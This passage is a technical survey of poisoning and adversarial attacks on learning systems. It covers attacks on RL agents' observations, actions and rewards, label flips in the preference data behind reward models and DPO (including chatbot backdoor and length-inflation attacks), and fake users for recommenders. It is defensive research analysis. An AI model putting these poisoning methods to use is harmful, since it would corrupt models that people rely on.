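| RoadRunner, A2C | 34,367 | 9,198 | 5,410 | – | 36,550 | 2,773 |

PA-AD had the lowest average score in all 13 combinations of game and victim. Against DQN in Pong, the average was −21, the lowest possible score. Its lead was sometimes negligible, as in Seaquest against DQN, where the averages differed by 33 and the standard deviations were above 800.

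The attacks in this comparison used different amounts of computation. The director trained on 5 million frames for each DQN victim and 10 million for each A2C victim, while the simple rules needed no training and took at most ten gradient steps per frame. An attacker with one short opportunity might reasonably prefer the momentum rule. But SA-RL trained on as many frames as PA-AD and barely lowered the victims' rewards.

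SA-RL does much better when observations are small. Sun and colleagues also attacked four simulated robots with continuous actions, whose observations have between 11 and 111 numbers. On HalfCheetah, which has 17, SA-RL lowered the reward to −660 and PA-AD only to −356. On Ant, which has 111, PA-AD lowered it to −2,580 and SA-RL only to −872. The PA-AD figures for the robots come from the strongest of 50 trained attackers, so a typical training run would probably do less damage.

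Sun and colleagues argue that the size of the attacker's learning problem matters more than any loss from the relaxation, since SA-RL needs no relaxation and still does worse than PA-AD. But the two attacks differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot separate the effects. The results against A2C are more useful evidence, because PA-AD used the relaxed objective there and still produced the lowest average reward in all six games.

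The Atari results also depend on fine control of the pixels. The budget for DQN in Pong was 0.0002 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring grey levels in a stored 8-bit image differ by about 0.0039, so this budget is about a twentieth of one level. No DQN budget in the main tests exceeded about a quarter of a level. If the attacker could only alter stored frames, rounding would erase the attack. The results therefore apply to an attacker who can change the network's input after the software has converted it to fractions. Sun and colleagues used larger budgets, up to three grey levels, when they tested victims trained to resist attacks.

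### Replacing the action

An attacker who intercepts an action must replace it with a single other action. A continuous relaxation would instead give each possible substitute a weight, and the attacker can use these weights as frequencies. Over thousands of intercepted actions, for example, the attacker can use one substitute 90% of the time and another 10%. Fractional weights on graph edges can't be applied this way, because an edge is either present or absent.

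Mixing actions does not help an attacker who only wants to lower the reward of a fixed policy and may replace any number of actions. The value changes in only one direction as one policy is gradually blended into another that differs in one state, so in each state some single action does at least as much damage as any mixture. The attacker can find that action in a table of action values, without using a gradient.

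*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* considers a harder goal, teaching a victim a target policy while the victim is still learning. The number of actions the attacker replaces and the number of steps on which the victim departs from the target policy should both grow much more slowly than the total number of steps.

The obvious method is to swap the best action and the target action whenever the victim chooses either one. The victim then gets the best results from the target action, so it learns to choose it. But the attacker has to replace that action every time the victim chooses it, so the number of replacements keeps growing. The victim also still receives the reward of the best action, so the attack does not harm it.

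A cheaper attack leaves the target action alone and makes every other action look worse. When the victim chooses a non-target action, the attacker substitutes the target action with probability 1 − α and the worst action with probability α. Let V be the value of following the target policy from the current state and m the value of taking the worst action first. To the victim, every non-target action then appears to be worth

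(1 − α)V + αm = V − α(V − m).

With V = 5, m = 1 and α = 0.1, non-target actions appear to be worth 4.6 and the target action 5. Choosing a non-target action therefore lowers the victim's expected reward by 0.4.

A good learning algorithm limits its total regret, which is the reward it loses compared with always acting optimally. If the victim's total regret in the altered environment is at most 400, it chooses non-target actions at most 400/0.4 = 1,000 times on average. In general, if R bounds the regret and Δ is the smallest gap V − m over all states and steps, the expected loss is at most R/(αΔ). The cost is no higher, because the attacker intervenes only when the victim chooses a non-target action. A victim that learns faster adopts the target policy sooner.

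The attack requires every state to have an action worse than the one the target policy chooses. An attacker with full knowledge of the environment should set α to 1 to maximize the gap.

Without that knowledge, the attacker has to find out which action is worst. The black-box attack, LCB-H, estimates the value of each action from observed rewards and subtracts a margin that shrinks as observations accumulate. The result is the action's lower confidence bound, and the attack uses the action with the lowest bound. For example, suppose one action has an estimate of 3.0 after 5 trials and another has 2.8 after 500. With a margin of 2 divided by the square root of the number of trials, their bounds are about 2.1 and 2.7. The attacker tries the first action again because its true value might be much lower than the estimate.

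The estimates should describe what happens when the victim follows the target policy, but the attacker also observes sequences in which it substituted other actions. LCB-H corrects for this by weighting the later rewards in each sequence. The weight is zero if the attacker inserted a suspected worst action at any later step. Otherwise, it is multiplied by 1/(1 − α) for each later step at which the attacker inserted the target action. LCB-H sets α to 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, so the weight never exceeds e, or about 2.7. For H = 10, the weight is at most (10/9)⁹ ≈ 2.6, but with α = 0.5 it could reach 2⁹ = 512, and a few sequences would dominate the estimate.

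The price of this stability is that the gap the victim sees shrinks by a factor of H, which also raises the bound on the cost. Exploration adds a further term,

307 · S · A · H⁴ · log(2SAT/p) / Δ²,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the total number of steps and p a chosen error rate. (The complete bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4p.) This term grows only with the logarithm of T, but it starts very high. The test environment had 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, and the simulations ran for a billion episodes, or 10 billion steps. Average rewards lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so Δ could be at most 0.6. The exploration term alone is then above 12 billion, and the bound permits the attacker to replace every action in the experiment.

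The measured cost was far lower. Against three learning algorithms, the cost and loss of LCB-H grew roughly logarithmically with the number of steps and almost matched those of an attacker who knew the environment and used the same α. The proof is therefore much more useful for showing how the cost grows than for predicting its size.

LCB-H keeps a separate estimate for every combination of state, action and step, which came to 500 estimates in this test. That is impractical for video games because the same frame may never appear twice. An attacker would have to share information between similar frames, for instance with a network that estimates action values. The attacker could still choose an action by comparing the estimates for the available actions, without optimising a fractional action.

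### Changing the reward

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies victims that keep a table of action values and update it after every step. Rewards are continuous, so the attacker can raise or lower each one by any amount up to Δ. The attacker wants the victim to prefer certain target actions in certain states. Each round counts as 1 if any of these preferences is missing and as 0 otherwise. The attacker minimises the total, which is a step function of the reward changes.

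An attack fails if its changes are too small. Poison of at most Δ per step shifts an action's value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run, where γ is the discount factor, or by 10Δ when γ = 0.9. The best action's value could fall by 10Δ while another's rises by 10Δ, so the victim still eventually learns the correct policy if the best action leads by more than 20Δ in every state. In an example with five states in a row, this makes the victim safe for any Δ below 0.0069.

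Zhang and colleagues replace the count of failed rounds with a surrogate, a margin loss on the victim's action values. For each target state, it takes

max(0, best non-target value − best target value + η),

where η is a small margin, and adds up the results.

Zhang and colleagues train a second reinforcement learner to choose the poison. They use TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, which suits the problem because the attacker's action is a single number, the amount added to the reward. The attacker also observes the victim's current table of values, so the poison can depend on what the victim has learned.

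They compared this with a hand-built method, the Fast Adaptive Attack, which calculates the necessary poison directly. Suppose the victim has just taken the target action, whose value would be 0.15 after a normal update, while the best other action has a value of 0.5. To make the target action better by a margin of 0.1, the attacker must raise its new value by 0.45. The victim's learning rate is 0.9, so adding 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 to the reward is enough.

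The method also controls where the victim goes. It ranks the target states from farthest to nearest and handles them one at a time. The attacker poisons rewards in other states to guide the victim to the current target state until the victim has learned the target action there. The victim keeps the target actions it has already learned.

In the five-state example with Δ = 1, the victim lacked the target policy for an average of 30.4 rounds under this attack. When TD3 started from this attack and learned adjustments to it, the average fell to 13. Another hand-built attack, which does not use the victim's current table, needed 9,430 rounds with Δ = 0.2. The lower limit explains only part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that even the best attacks that don't use the table needed a number of rounds that grew exponentially with the number of states. At Δ = 0.1, however, observing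 the table no longer gave the attacker an advantage.

Zhang and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the contributions of TD3 and the hand-built attack, using chains of 6 and 12 states and a 10-by-10 grid with two different sets of targets. The hand-built attack produced all the target actions in all four cases, while TD3 on its own never did. On one set of grid targets, the hand-built attack took about 1,000 steps, and TD3 reduced this to about 500 when it started from that attack. On the other set, TD3 added little because the hand-built order was already good, as the farthest target state was also the beginning of a path through all the others.

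Zhang and colleagues suspect that TD3 failed on its own because random exploration seldom led the victim to the rarer target states. If so, the surrogate did not cause the failure, since TD3 produced the best attacks with the same surrogate once it had a good starting point. They did not train TD3 on the original count of failed rounds, so how much the surrogate helped is unknown. The experiment does show that a smooth objective is not enough when the attacker's optimiser rarely encounters the situations that matter.

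The guarantee for the hand-built attack requires a Δ large enough that the attacker never has to reduce the calculated poison. Its bound on the number of rounds also contains the factor (A/ε)ᵏ, where A is the number of actions, ε the victim's rate of random exploration and k the number of target states. With two actions and ε = 0.1, this factor is 20 for one target state, 400 for two and 8,000 for three. The attack was faster than the bound suggests in the experiments on chains, where the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of states.

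### What relaxed actions cost a learner

Some reinforcement learners relax their own actions during training. Their results suggest what an attacker could expect from training a policy to choose substitute actions in the same way. One example is MADDPG, an algorithm that trains several learners in a shared environment. Each learner has a critic, a network that estimates the value of all the learners' actions together. MADDPG improves a learner's policy by following the gradient of the critic's output with respect to that learner's own action.

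With a finite set of moves, this gradient doesn't exist, so MADDPG uses the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax. A benchmark study found that MADDPG performed much worse in grid worlds, where moves are discrete, and suggested the relaxation's bias as a possible cause.

Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, tested four alternatives to MADDPG's original gradient estimator, Gumbel-Softmax with a temperature of 1, on nine grid-world tasks. The first three were a lower fixed temperature, a temperature that fell during training, and an estimator that averages over many noise values for the same action. The fourth, Gapped Straight-Through, replaces the Gumbel noise with two fixed adjustments to the scores. It gave the largest improvement, with faster learning and returns up to 55% higher than the original estimator's.

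The 55% figure is the largest gain, and it compares two ways of estimating the gradient. It therefore indicates how much can be lost by using a poor estimator, and the total loss from relaxing the action could be higher or lower. The result also doesn't confirm that bias was the problem, because Gapped Straight-Through was designed to reduce variance.

Tilbury and colleagues cite exploration as a reason to start with a high temperature, since relaxation places some weight on other actions. In the straight-through version, however, the temperature does not affect which action is sampled. It can change exploration only indirectly, through the policy the learner acquires.

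The critic's gradients may also be unreliable if it learns only from discrete actions. Henaff and colleagues reduced this problem in planning by adding noise to the training actions.

With few actions, the learner can avoid these slopes by computing the exact gradient of the expected value. If it has five moves and the other learners' actions are fixed, this takes five evaluations of the critic per update. This removes the relaxation bias but not the critic's errors. An attacker choosing among five substitute actions could train a policy the same way.

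Action values already include the consequences of later choices, so a reinforcement learner with five actions can compare five options at each step instead of listing the almost 10 million possible sequences of ten choices. PA-AD's director uses this principle to select a target action. The method requires much more computation when a single step offers thousands of options, or when the attacker must choose a whole set of changes before seeing any result.

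## Flipping preference and training labels

An attacker who flips training labels must choose all the flips before the victim trains, and finds out whether they worked together only after training. The first attacks of this kind, in 2011 and 2012, targeted support vector machines, a classical type of classifier. Wu and colleagues note that these early attacks used principled optimisation, while later attacks on neural networks relied heavily on problem-specific heuristics. Most of them aimed to raise the classifier's overall error.

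Flipped preferences are harder to detect than flipped labels because a preference has no correct answer to check it against, whereas a defender can check whether a picture labeled "cat" shows a cat. The attacker's aim is also often narrower, such as making the victim model rank one product or chatbot answer higher.

### Learning from comparisons

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the rewards of two outcomes x and y into the probability that a person prefers y:

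P(y preferred to x) = exp(R(y)) / (exp(R(x)) + exp(R(y))).

If R(x) = 2 and R(y) = 1, a person prefers x with probability 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the sum of −log P over the recorded preferences. A recorded preference for x adds 0.31 to this loss, and one for y adds 1.31. Flipping a label always changes the loss by the difference between the two rewards, which is 1 here.

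Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss but replaces the reward with β log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)), where π is the policy being trained, π₀ is a fixed reference policy and β is a constant. An answer's reward is therefore high if the policy being trained gives it a higher probability than the reference policy does.

Wu and colleagues study an attacker who flips at most k labels to promote or demote a target outcome. For promotion, they target the outcome that a reward model trained on clean data ranks lowest, and for demotion, the one it ranks highest, so the target has to move as far as possible. Getting the necessary access may not be hard, since one public safety dataset contains about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators. Four dishonest annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it.

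### The gradient attack

In place of the number of comparisons that the target c wins, Wu and colleagues maximise a surrogate, the target's reward minus the average reward of the outcomes in the dataset:

U = R(c) − average R(x).

The surrogate U can improve without the target winning any more comparisons. Suppose the target has a reward of 1 and four other outcomes have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10. The target beats three of the four, and U is −1.5. Lowering the last reward from 10 to 2 raises U to 0.5, but the target still beats only three.

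To relax the flips, the attacker lets each label take any value between 0 (x preferred) and 1 (y preferred). This relaxation causes fewer problems than most, because a fractional label only weights two losses and the network never receives a mixture as input. A label of 0.5 naturally means that the person is indifferent. But the trained parameters depend nonlinearly on the labels, so the slope for a small change in a label can still be a poor estimate of the effect of a full flip.

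For a comparison that x won and y lost, the slope of U with respect to the label is

(∇R(c) − average ∇R)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇R(y) − ∇R(x)),

where the gradients are with respect to the reward model's parameters and H is the Hessian of the training loss. The last bracket gives the direction in which the flip pushes the parameters. H⁻¹ converts that push into the change after retraining, and the first bracket measures how much the change helps the target.

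To allow for the victim's unknown starting point, the algorithm averages over several networks:

1. Initialise several networks at random.
2. For each network, compute the slope for every label, normalise the slopes, and move the labels one step in that direction.
3. Clip each label to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Average the label changes over the networks.
5. Flip the k labels with the largest average changes.

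For example, suppose two networks give changes of (0.6, 0, 0.3, 0.1) and (0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) for four comparisons. The averages are 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.10, so with a budget of two, the attacker flips the first and third. The third is chosen because it helps with both networks, although it isn't the best choice for either.

Wu and colleagues describe the method as a sequence of gradient steps followed by rounding, but their printed algorithm takes only one step per network. As printed, the attack never computes a gradient at a fractional label. It ranks single flips by their slopes and uses the relaxation only to define those slopes. The printed algorithm also has no step that trains the networks first, although the formula with H⁻¹ describes how parameters respond once training has finished.

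Wu and colleagues also prove that, given enough samples, maximising wins against outcomes in the dataset works nearly as well as maximising wins against future outcomes. But if the possible reward functions form a ten-dimensional vector space, their bound requires about 700,000 samples to come within 0.1 of the best win rate with 95% confidence. None of the datasets they attacked was nearly that large.

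### Flipping the nearest comparisons

Wu and colleagues' alternative, rank-by-distance, takes the losing outcome of every comparison, measures how far it is from the target, and flips the k comparisons with the smallest distances. For demotion it uses the winning outcomes instead. They tried three distances: the ordinary distance between the outcomes' features, the difference between their rewards under a model trained on clean data, and the distance between their embeddings inside that model. The first requires no model of the victim.

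The slope formula suggests why such a simple rule can work. In a linear reward model, ∇R(x) is the feature vector of x. Suppose the loser of a comparison is almost identical to the target and the winner is close to the average outcome. Both brackets in the formula are then nearly the same vector w, so the slope is roughly wᵀH⁻¹w, which is positive because the training loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum. Under these conditions, the nearest comparisons would also rank highly by gradient.

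The formula also shows how rank-by-distance can fail. The rule ignores the winner, so it may flip a comparison between two near-copies of the target. Their gradients almost cancel in the last bracket, so the flip has very little effect.

### Results by domain

Wu and colleagues tested the attacks on three simulated robots, three Atari games, Amazon product reviews and a dataset of safe and unsafe chatbot answers. In the robot and Atari tests, the simulator's score replaced human comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. The success rates below are for the best attack, and the budgets are percentages of the training comparisons.

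| Victim and goal | Success of the best attack | Which method did better |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper robot, promotion | Over 60% at a 5% budget, about 90% at 10% | Gradient, but similar up to 5% |
| Reacher and Walker2D robots, promotion | Just over 50% at 10% | Gradient, but similar up to 5% |
| Hopper robot, demotion | Nearly 100% at 1% | Distance at small budgets |
| Atari games, promotion | Nearly 50% at 5% | Little difference |
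| Atari games, demotion | Similar to promotion | Distance in nearly all cases |
| Amazon reviews, neural reward model | 60–70% at 1%, 100% at 5% | Distance, by a wide margin |
| Amazon reviews, linear reward model | 100% at 10% | Gradient, slightly |
| Chatbot answers, LLaMA-7B reward model | 100% at 0.3% | Only distance tested |

These comparisons use the best variant of each method, which an attacker could not always identify in advance. Feature distance was the best of the three distances for the Atari game Qbert and the worst for Breakout. For Atari, the best variant of the gradient attack compressed the images to 20 numbers with principal component analysis and then attacked a small substitute network. Approximating H⁻¹ on the full network took about 12 hours per attack.

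The attacks were also hard to notice, because the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons fell only slightly, especially at budgets of 5% or less.

### Testing the explanations

The 0.3% result comes from a single run and involves no gradient attack, so it is not evidence that distance works better than the gradient on text. Wu and colleagues attribute the high success rate to repetition. The dataset has a limited set of prompts and answers, so many comparisons contain an answer identical or very similar to the target, and flipping any of them affects the target directly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the attack with the duplicates removed.

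The percentage also understates the size of the attack, since 0.3% of 30,000 comparisons is about 90 flips. The demotion attack on Hopper reached nearly the same success rate with about a dozen flips, or 1% of at most 1,250 comparisons.

A poisoned reward model matters most if it changes the chatbot trained with it. Wu and colleagues tested this with a randomly chosen target answer, which the chatbot gave less than 1% of the time without an attack. Flipping 1% of the labels raised that rate to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%. The poisoning therefore carries over to the chatbot, although both budgets are larger than 0.3%.

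Wu and colleagues point out that the gradient attack, which the distance-based attack sometimes beat, is a heuristic. It relaxes discrete labels and, with high-dimensional inputs, also relies on compression. The Amazon results help separate these causes. Both reward models used the same reviews and rounding rule, yet the gradient attack did slightly better against the linear model and much worse against the neural one. Discrete labels alone cannot explain this reversal. Compression is a more likely cause, though a neural model may also respond less predictably to whole flips. Wu and colleagues report only the success of the finished attacks, not the value of the relaxed objective, so the integrality gap and the rounding loss remain unknown.

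The attacker's uncertainty about the victim's initial parameters seems to matter too. One variant of the gradient attack first trains a network on clean data, then computes the gradients at the trained parameters. It almost never succeeded against the robots' neural reward models. Wu and colleagues suspect that it fits one particular network too closely. Their results for the linear reward model support this, since the variant did better there than averaging over random networks. Training a linear reward model is a convex problem, so the attacker's copy and the victim should end up with much the same parameters wherever they start.

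### When every flip is a fixed vector

The fixed-shift theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to DPO with a log-linear policy, in which π(a|s) is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(s,a)) for fixed features ψ. Linear reward models have the same property.

Let d be the winner's features minus the loser's. The normalising constants cancel, so the loss on the comparison is −log σ(z), where z = β d·(θ − θ₀), θ₀ holds the reference policy's parameters and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Its gradient is

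−β σ(−z) d.

Flipping the label reverses the signs of d and z, which gives the gradient

+β σ(z) d.

The flip therefore changes the gradient by β(σ(z) + σ(−z))d, which equals βd for every z because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. For example, the gradient moves from −0.12βd to +0.88βd at z = 2, and from −0.5βd to +0.5βd at z = 0.

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at parameters θ†. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, and let vᵢ be the change in that gradient from flipping comparison i. The gradient at θ† must be zero after the attack, so the vectors for the flipped comparisons must add up to −g. A penalty on distance from the reference parameters makes the loss strongly convex, so it has only one minimum. If the sum is a distance ε from −g, the trained parameters end within ε/m of θ†, where m is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss.

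Suppose there are two features, the required sum is (1, 1), and the attacker can flip four comparisons.

| Comparison | Shift from flipping it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.8) | 1.20 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.61 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.98 |

Flipping comparisons 3 and 4 gives exactly the required sum, (1, 1). No single flip can reach it, because the sum has length 1.41 and the longest vector has length 1.20. The closest single flip is comparison 2, which misses by 0.22.

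### Whole-number coefficients

The attacker could relax the zeros and ones to arbitrary whole numbers instead of fractions. The sums that whole-number coefficients can produce form a lattice, a regular grid of points, and good approximate methods can find a lattice point near a target.

In the example, such a method could return comparison 1 with a coefficient of 2, which also gives (1, 1). But flipping a label twice restores the original label, and reducing the coefficient to 1 leaves a sum of (0.5, 0.5), which misses the target by 0.71. Negative coefficients are also unusable because they would mean undoing flips that the attacker never made. Searching only for the nearest lattice point also ignores the number of flips.

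Yang and colleagues' Binary-Aware Lattice Attack therefore gives each comparison an extra coordinate of its own, with value M. For coefficients zᵢ, the squared distance to the target becomes

‖Σ zᵢvᵢ + g‖² + M² Σ zᵢ².

The second term adds 4M² when the attack uses one comparison twice and 2M² when it flips two comparisons once each. The attack first applies the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, which describes the same lattice with shorter, more nearly perpendicular vectors. Babai's nearest-plane algorithm then rounds the coefficients one at a time, accounting for earlier roundings. Finally, the attack clips any values outside the range from 0 to 1.

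The result depends on M. With M = 0.1, the objective is 0.02 for flipping comparisons 3 and 4, 0.04 for using comparison 1 twice, and 0.06 for flipping comparison 2 alone, so minimizing it selects the correct pair. With M = 0.5, the objective is 0.50 for the correct pair and only 0.30 for flipping comparison 2 alone. With M = 1.5, flipping nothing gives the lowest objective.

Yang and colleagues prove that if M is large enough, the optimal solution has no coefficient outside the range −1 to 1. They also prove that if M is small enough, the optimal solution is the smallest set of flips that reaches the target exactly. In the example, the first guarantee requires M to be at least about 1.47 and the second requires it to be below 0.22, so no value satisfies both. Both guarantees also apply to the true optimum, which Babai's algorithm only approximates. Its worst-case error factor grows exponentially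 with the number of comparisons.

The same conflict appeared in the experiments. With 20 random vectors and five flips to find, the thresholds were 1.69 and 0.68. On 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with seven flips to find, they were 6.72 and 1.32. In both cases the attack found nearly all the flips at small M and got rapidly worse above the lower threshold. The attack apparently didn't need the clean coefficients that a large M guarantees, and setting M high enough to guarantee them would have ruined it.

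### Matching pursuit

The lattice calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many comparisons, so Yang and colleagues also propose a greedy method, the Binary Matching Pursuit Attack. It tracks the remainder r, the part of the target that the chosen flips have not yet covered. In each round it picks the unused comparison with the largest |vᵢ·r|/‖vᵢ‖ and subtracts vᵢ from r. It stops when r is small enough or the budget runs out.

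In the example, this method fails with a budget of two. It first picks comparison 1, which points exactly towards (1, 1) but is too short, leaving a remainder of (0.5, 0.5). It then picks comparison 2, which overshoots and leaves a remainder of (−0.4, −0.3). Flipping comparison 2 alone would have come closer to (1, 1).

The absolute value in the selection rule can also cause trouble, because a vector that points directly away from the remainder scores as highly as one that points towards it, even though flipping that comparison makes the remainder longer. An attacker could avoid this by dropping the absolute value.

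Greedy selection is reliable when the vectors point in clearly different directions. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. Yang and colleagues prove that the method finds all K flips of an exact solution if

μ < b / ((2K − 1)B),

where b and B are the lengths of the shortest and longest vectors. The example would need a coherence below 0.17, but comparisons 1 and 2 are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.998. Low coherence also limits the attacker. No set of k flips can reach the target exactly if the squared length of g exceeds B²(k + μk(k − 1)), because k short vectors in different directions cannot add up to a long one.

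The condition proved stricter than necessary in practice. With 200 random vectors and a coherence of 0.197, it held for at most three flips. The method found those perfectly, and its accuracy declined only gradually as the number of flips increased. On real data, Yang and colleagues tested two sets of 401 comparisons, each with ten flips to find. The method recovered more flips from the set with a coherence of 0.263 than from a random set with a coherence of 0.807. On a smaller problem with 50 comparisons, the lattice attack and matching pursuit both found all seven flips, but the lattice attack took 0.69 seconds and matching pursuit took 0.00014 seconds.

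These tests are easier than they look. Yang and colleagues chose the flips first and computed the target from them, so an exact solution always existed. The tests also never had more vectors than dimensions: 20 in 64 dimensions, 200 in 200, and 50 or 401 in 768. If the vectors are linearly independent, as random ones almost always are, only one set of real coefficients reaches the target, and it consists of the planted zeros and ones. An attacker could then relax the coefficients to any real numbers, solve a system of linear equations and read off the flips, with no rounding at all. (Real comparisons that share answers can break this independence.)

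A full dataset would be a harder test. With 20,000 comparisons and 768 features, many fractional solutions can reach the same target, and most of them are far from any set of whole flips. If the attacker chooses the target policy freely, there may also be no exact solution.

Yang and colleagues also retrained the victim after the attack. Its policy differed from the clean one by 0.224, measured as a sum of absolute differences in probability. In the other tests on real data, the policies from the recovered and planted flips differed by only about 0.012. This small difference is weak evidence of accurate recovery, because it hardly changed even at values of M where the lattice attack missed many of the planted flips.

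### Neural policies

For a neural policy, flipping a comparison between a winner a and a loser a′ shifts the DPO gradient by

β(∇ log π(a|s) − ∇ log π(a′|s)).

This formula is exact, but both gradients now depend on the policy's parameters, so the shift changes during training. The attacker can compute all the shifts at the target parameters θ† and look for a subset that cancels the clean gradient there. This requires a separate gradient for every comparison, whereas a log-linear policy requires only a subtraction of features.

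An exact solution still makes the gradient zero at θ†, but training may end at another point where the gradient is zero. If a small gradient remains at θ†, the trained parameters can also be far from θ† without strong convexity. The attacker would have to retrain a network to find out whether the flips work.

### Ranking flips by their size

An attacker without a particular target policy can flip the comparisons with the longest vectors. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested these top-impact flips alongside random flips and flips chosen by matching pursuit. They flipped 30% of a log-linear policy's 160,000 training comparisons, which they describe as a stress test rather than a realistic amount.

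Of the three ways to choose flips, only matching pursuit targets a particular policy. Random flips shift the gradient, on average, by 30% of the sum of all the vectors, so they mainly weaken the preferences in the data. Top-impact flipping picks the comparisons whose flips shift the gradient most, regardless of direction. In the four-comparison example, it would pick comparisons 2 and 4, whose vectors sum to (1.3, 1.7), 0.76 away from the target.

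A defender can compute the same ranking, because flipping a label reverses its vector without changing the length. Yang and colleagues' defence, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the longest vectors before training, whether or not their labels are false. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's policy and a policy trained on clean data, over sets of 100 candidate answers. Under the top-impact attack, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is close to the best case for the defence, because if an attacker flips exactly the K longest vectors, trimming removes every flip.

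Trimming helped much less against matching pursuit, where the divergence fell from 0.130 to 0.118. Both victims also used a penalty on distance from the reference policy. Directed flips can work through comparisons of ordinary length, which the defence keeps. The victim of top-impact flips trained without the penalty, so its higher divergence of 0.155 does not show that top-impact flips are the stronger attack.

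Other rankings use what the attacker knows about the goal or the victim. RankPoison, from *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Large Language Models* (2023), makes a chatbot write longer answers, which raises its running costs. It flips comparisons in which the preferred answer is much shorter than the rejected one. The attacker needs no gradient, because answer length is easy to measure and directly related to the goal.

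*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by a DPO score, the weight that multiplies a comparison's gradient in DPO training. Computing the score requires only the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give to the two answers. The paper uses it for backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough, whereas earlier attacks on chatbots trained with a separate reward model needed at least 4%.

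The fixed-shift theorem gives no reason to expect this score to work for a log-linear policy. The score corresponds to σ(−z) before a flip and σ(z) after it, and because these add up to 1, the size of the shift depends only on the features. In a neural network, the features change during training, so a comparison with a large weight may have more influence on what the network learns. That could explain the score's success, but testing it directly would require comparing the score with a ranking by vector length on the same neural victim.

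## Choosing items for fake users of recommender systems

Flipping labels requires control over existing data, but an attacker can poison a recommender by registering a few fake users whose ratings or clicks push a target item into real users' recommendations. Many sites publish their users' ratings, so the attacker can often collect much of the training data beforehand. Each fake user gives the target the highest rating and rates a limited number of other items, called fillers, to resemble a real user. Researchers usually measure success by the hit ratio, the share of real users whose recommendation list contains the target.

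The attacker must choose the fillers and their ratings. A catalogue of 15,442 items contains about 2.4 × 10⁶⁵ different sets of 20 fillers for a single fake user.

### Profiles built by rule

Early attackers filled these profiles by fixed rules. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, use four of them as baselines:

- A random profile takes fillers at random and draws their ratings from a normal distribution fitted to all ratings.
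- An average profile also takes random fillers, but draws each rating from a distribution fitted to that item's own ratings.
- A popular-item profile, or bandwagon profile, takes 20% of its fillers from the items with high average scores and the rest at random.
- A co-visitation profile favours items that real users often rate together with the target.

Fake profiles with randomly chosen filler items often bear little resemblance to real users. In the Amazon video data that Chen and colleagues used, users rated 10 of 2,525 items on average, so a profile with ten random fillers shares about 0.04 of them with a typical user. Fixed rules for choosing fillers also produce predictable profiles. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that defenders can detect such profiles once they have worked out the rule.

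### A relaxed attack from start to end

In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) attack a recommender based on matrix factorisation. The recommender learns a vector xⱼ for every user j and a vector yᵢ for every item i, and predicts user j's rating of item i as xⱼ·yᵢ. Training minimises the squared error on known ratings plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on the squared lengths of the vectors.

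The attack creates fake users one at a time:

1. Let the fake user's rating wᵢ of every item take any value from 0 to the maximum.
2. Fit the user and item vectors to the real ratings and the fake ones.
3. Take gradient steps on a smooth stand-in for the hit ratio, clipping the ratings to their range.
4. Keep the n items with the largest wᵢ as fillers.
5. Give the target the maximum rating, and draw each filler's rating from a normal distribution with that item's real mean and variance.
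6. Add the fake user to the data and start on the next one.

The stand-in, which the attacker minimises, is

Σⱼ Σᵢ g(xⱼ·yᵢ − xⱼ·yₜ) + η Σᵢ wᵢ, with g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x/b)),

where t is the target and i runs over the items in user j's current list. Each term is close to 1 if item i beats the target and close to 0 if the target wins. The second sum keeps most ratings small, in place of a strict limit on the number of fillers.

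Unlike the hit ratio, this surrogate can still improve after the target enters a user's list of ten. The target enters as soon as it beats the last item, which lowers the sum only from about 10 to 9, so the optimiser can keep improving the target's position for that user. Fang and colleagues set b to 0.01, which makes g almost a step function. Its slope is 25 when the target ties with a competitor, 0.66 when it trails by 0.05 stars, and 0.0000002 when it trails by 0.2 stars, so users for whom the target is far behind have almost no influence on the gradient.

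Fang and colleagues sum over only 400 influential users, those whose removal would most change the predictions for the target. They choose these users greedily and prove that the 63% guarantee applies. But they define a group's influence as the sum of its members' separate influences, so taking the 400 users with the highest influence gives exactly the best group.

The gradient itself is an approximation. Differentiating the condition for optimal item vectors, while holding all user vectors fixed, gives

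∂yᵢ/∂wᵢ = (λI + Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ + zzᵀ)⁻¹ z,

where z is the fake user's vector and the sum covers the real users who rated item i. Under this formula a filler's rating affects only the filler's own vector. In a real training run, rating jazz albums highly also moves z towards jazz fans, and the fake five-star rating then pulls the target in the same direction. The formula misses this effect because it holds z fixed.

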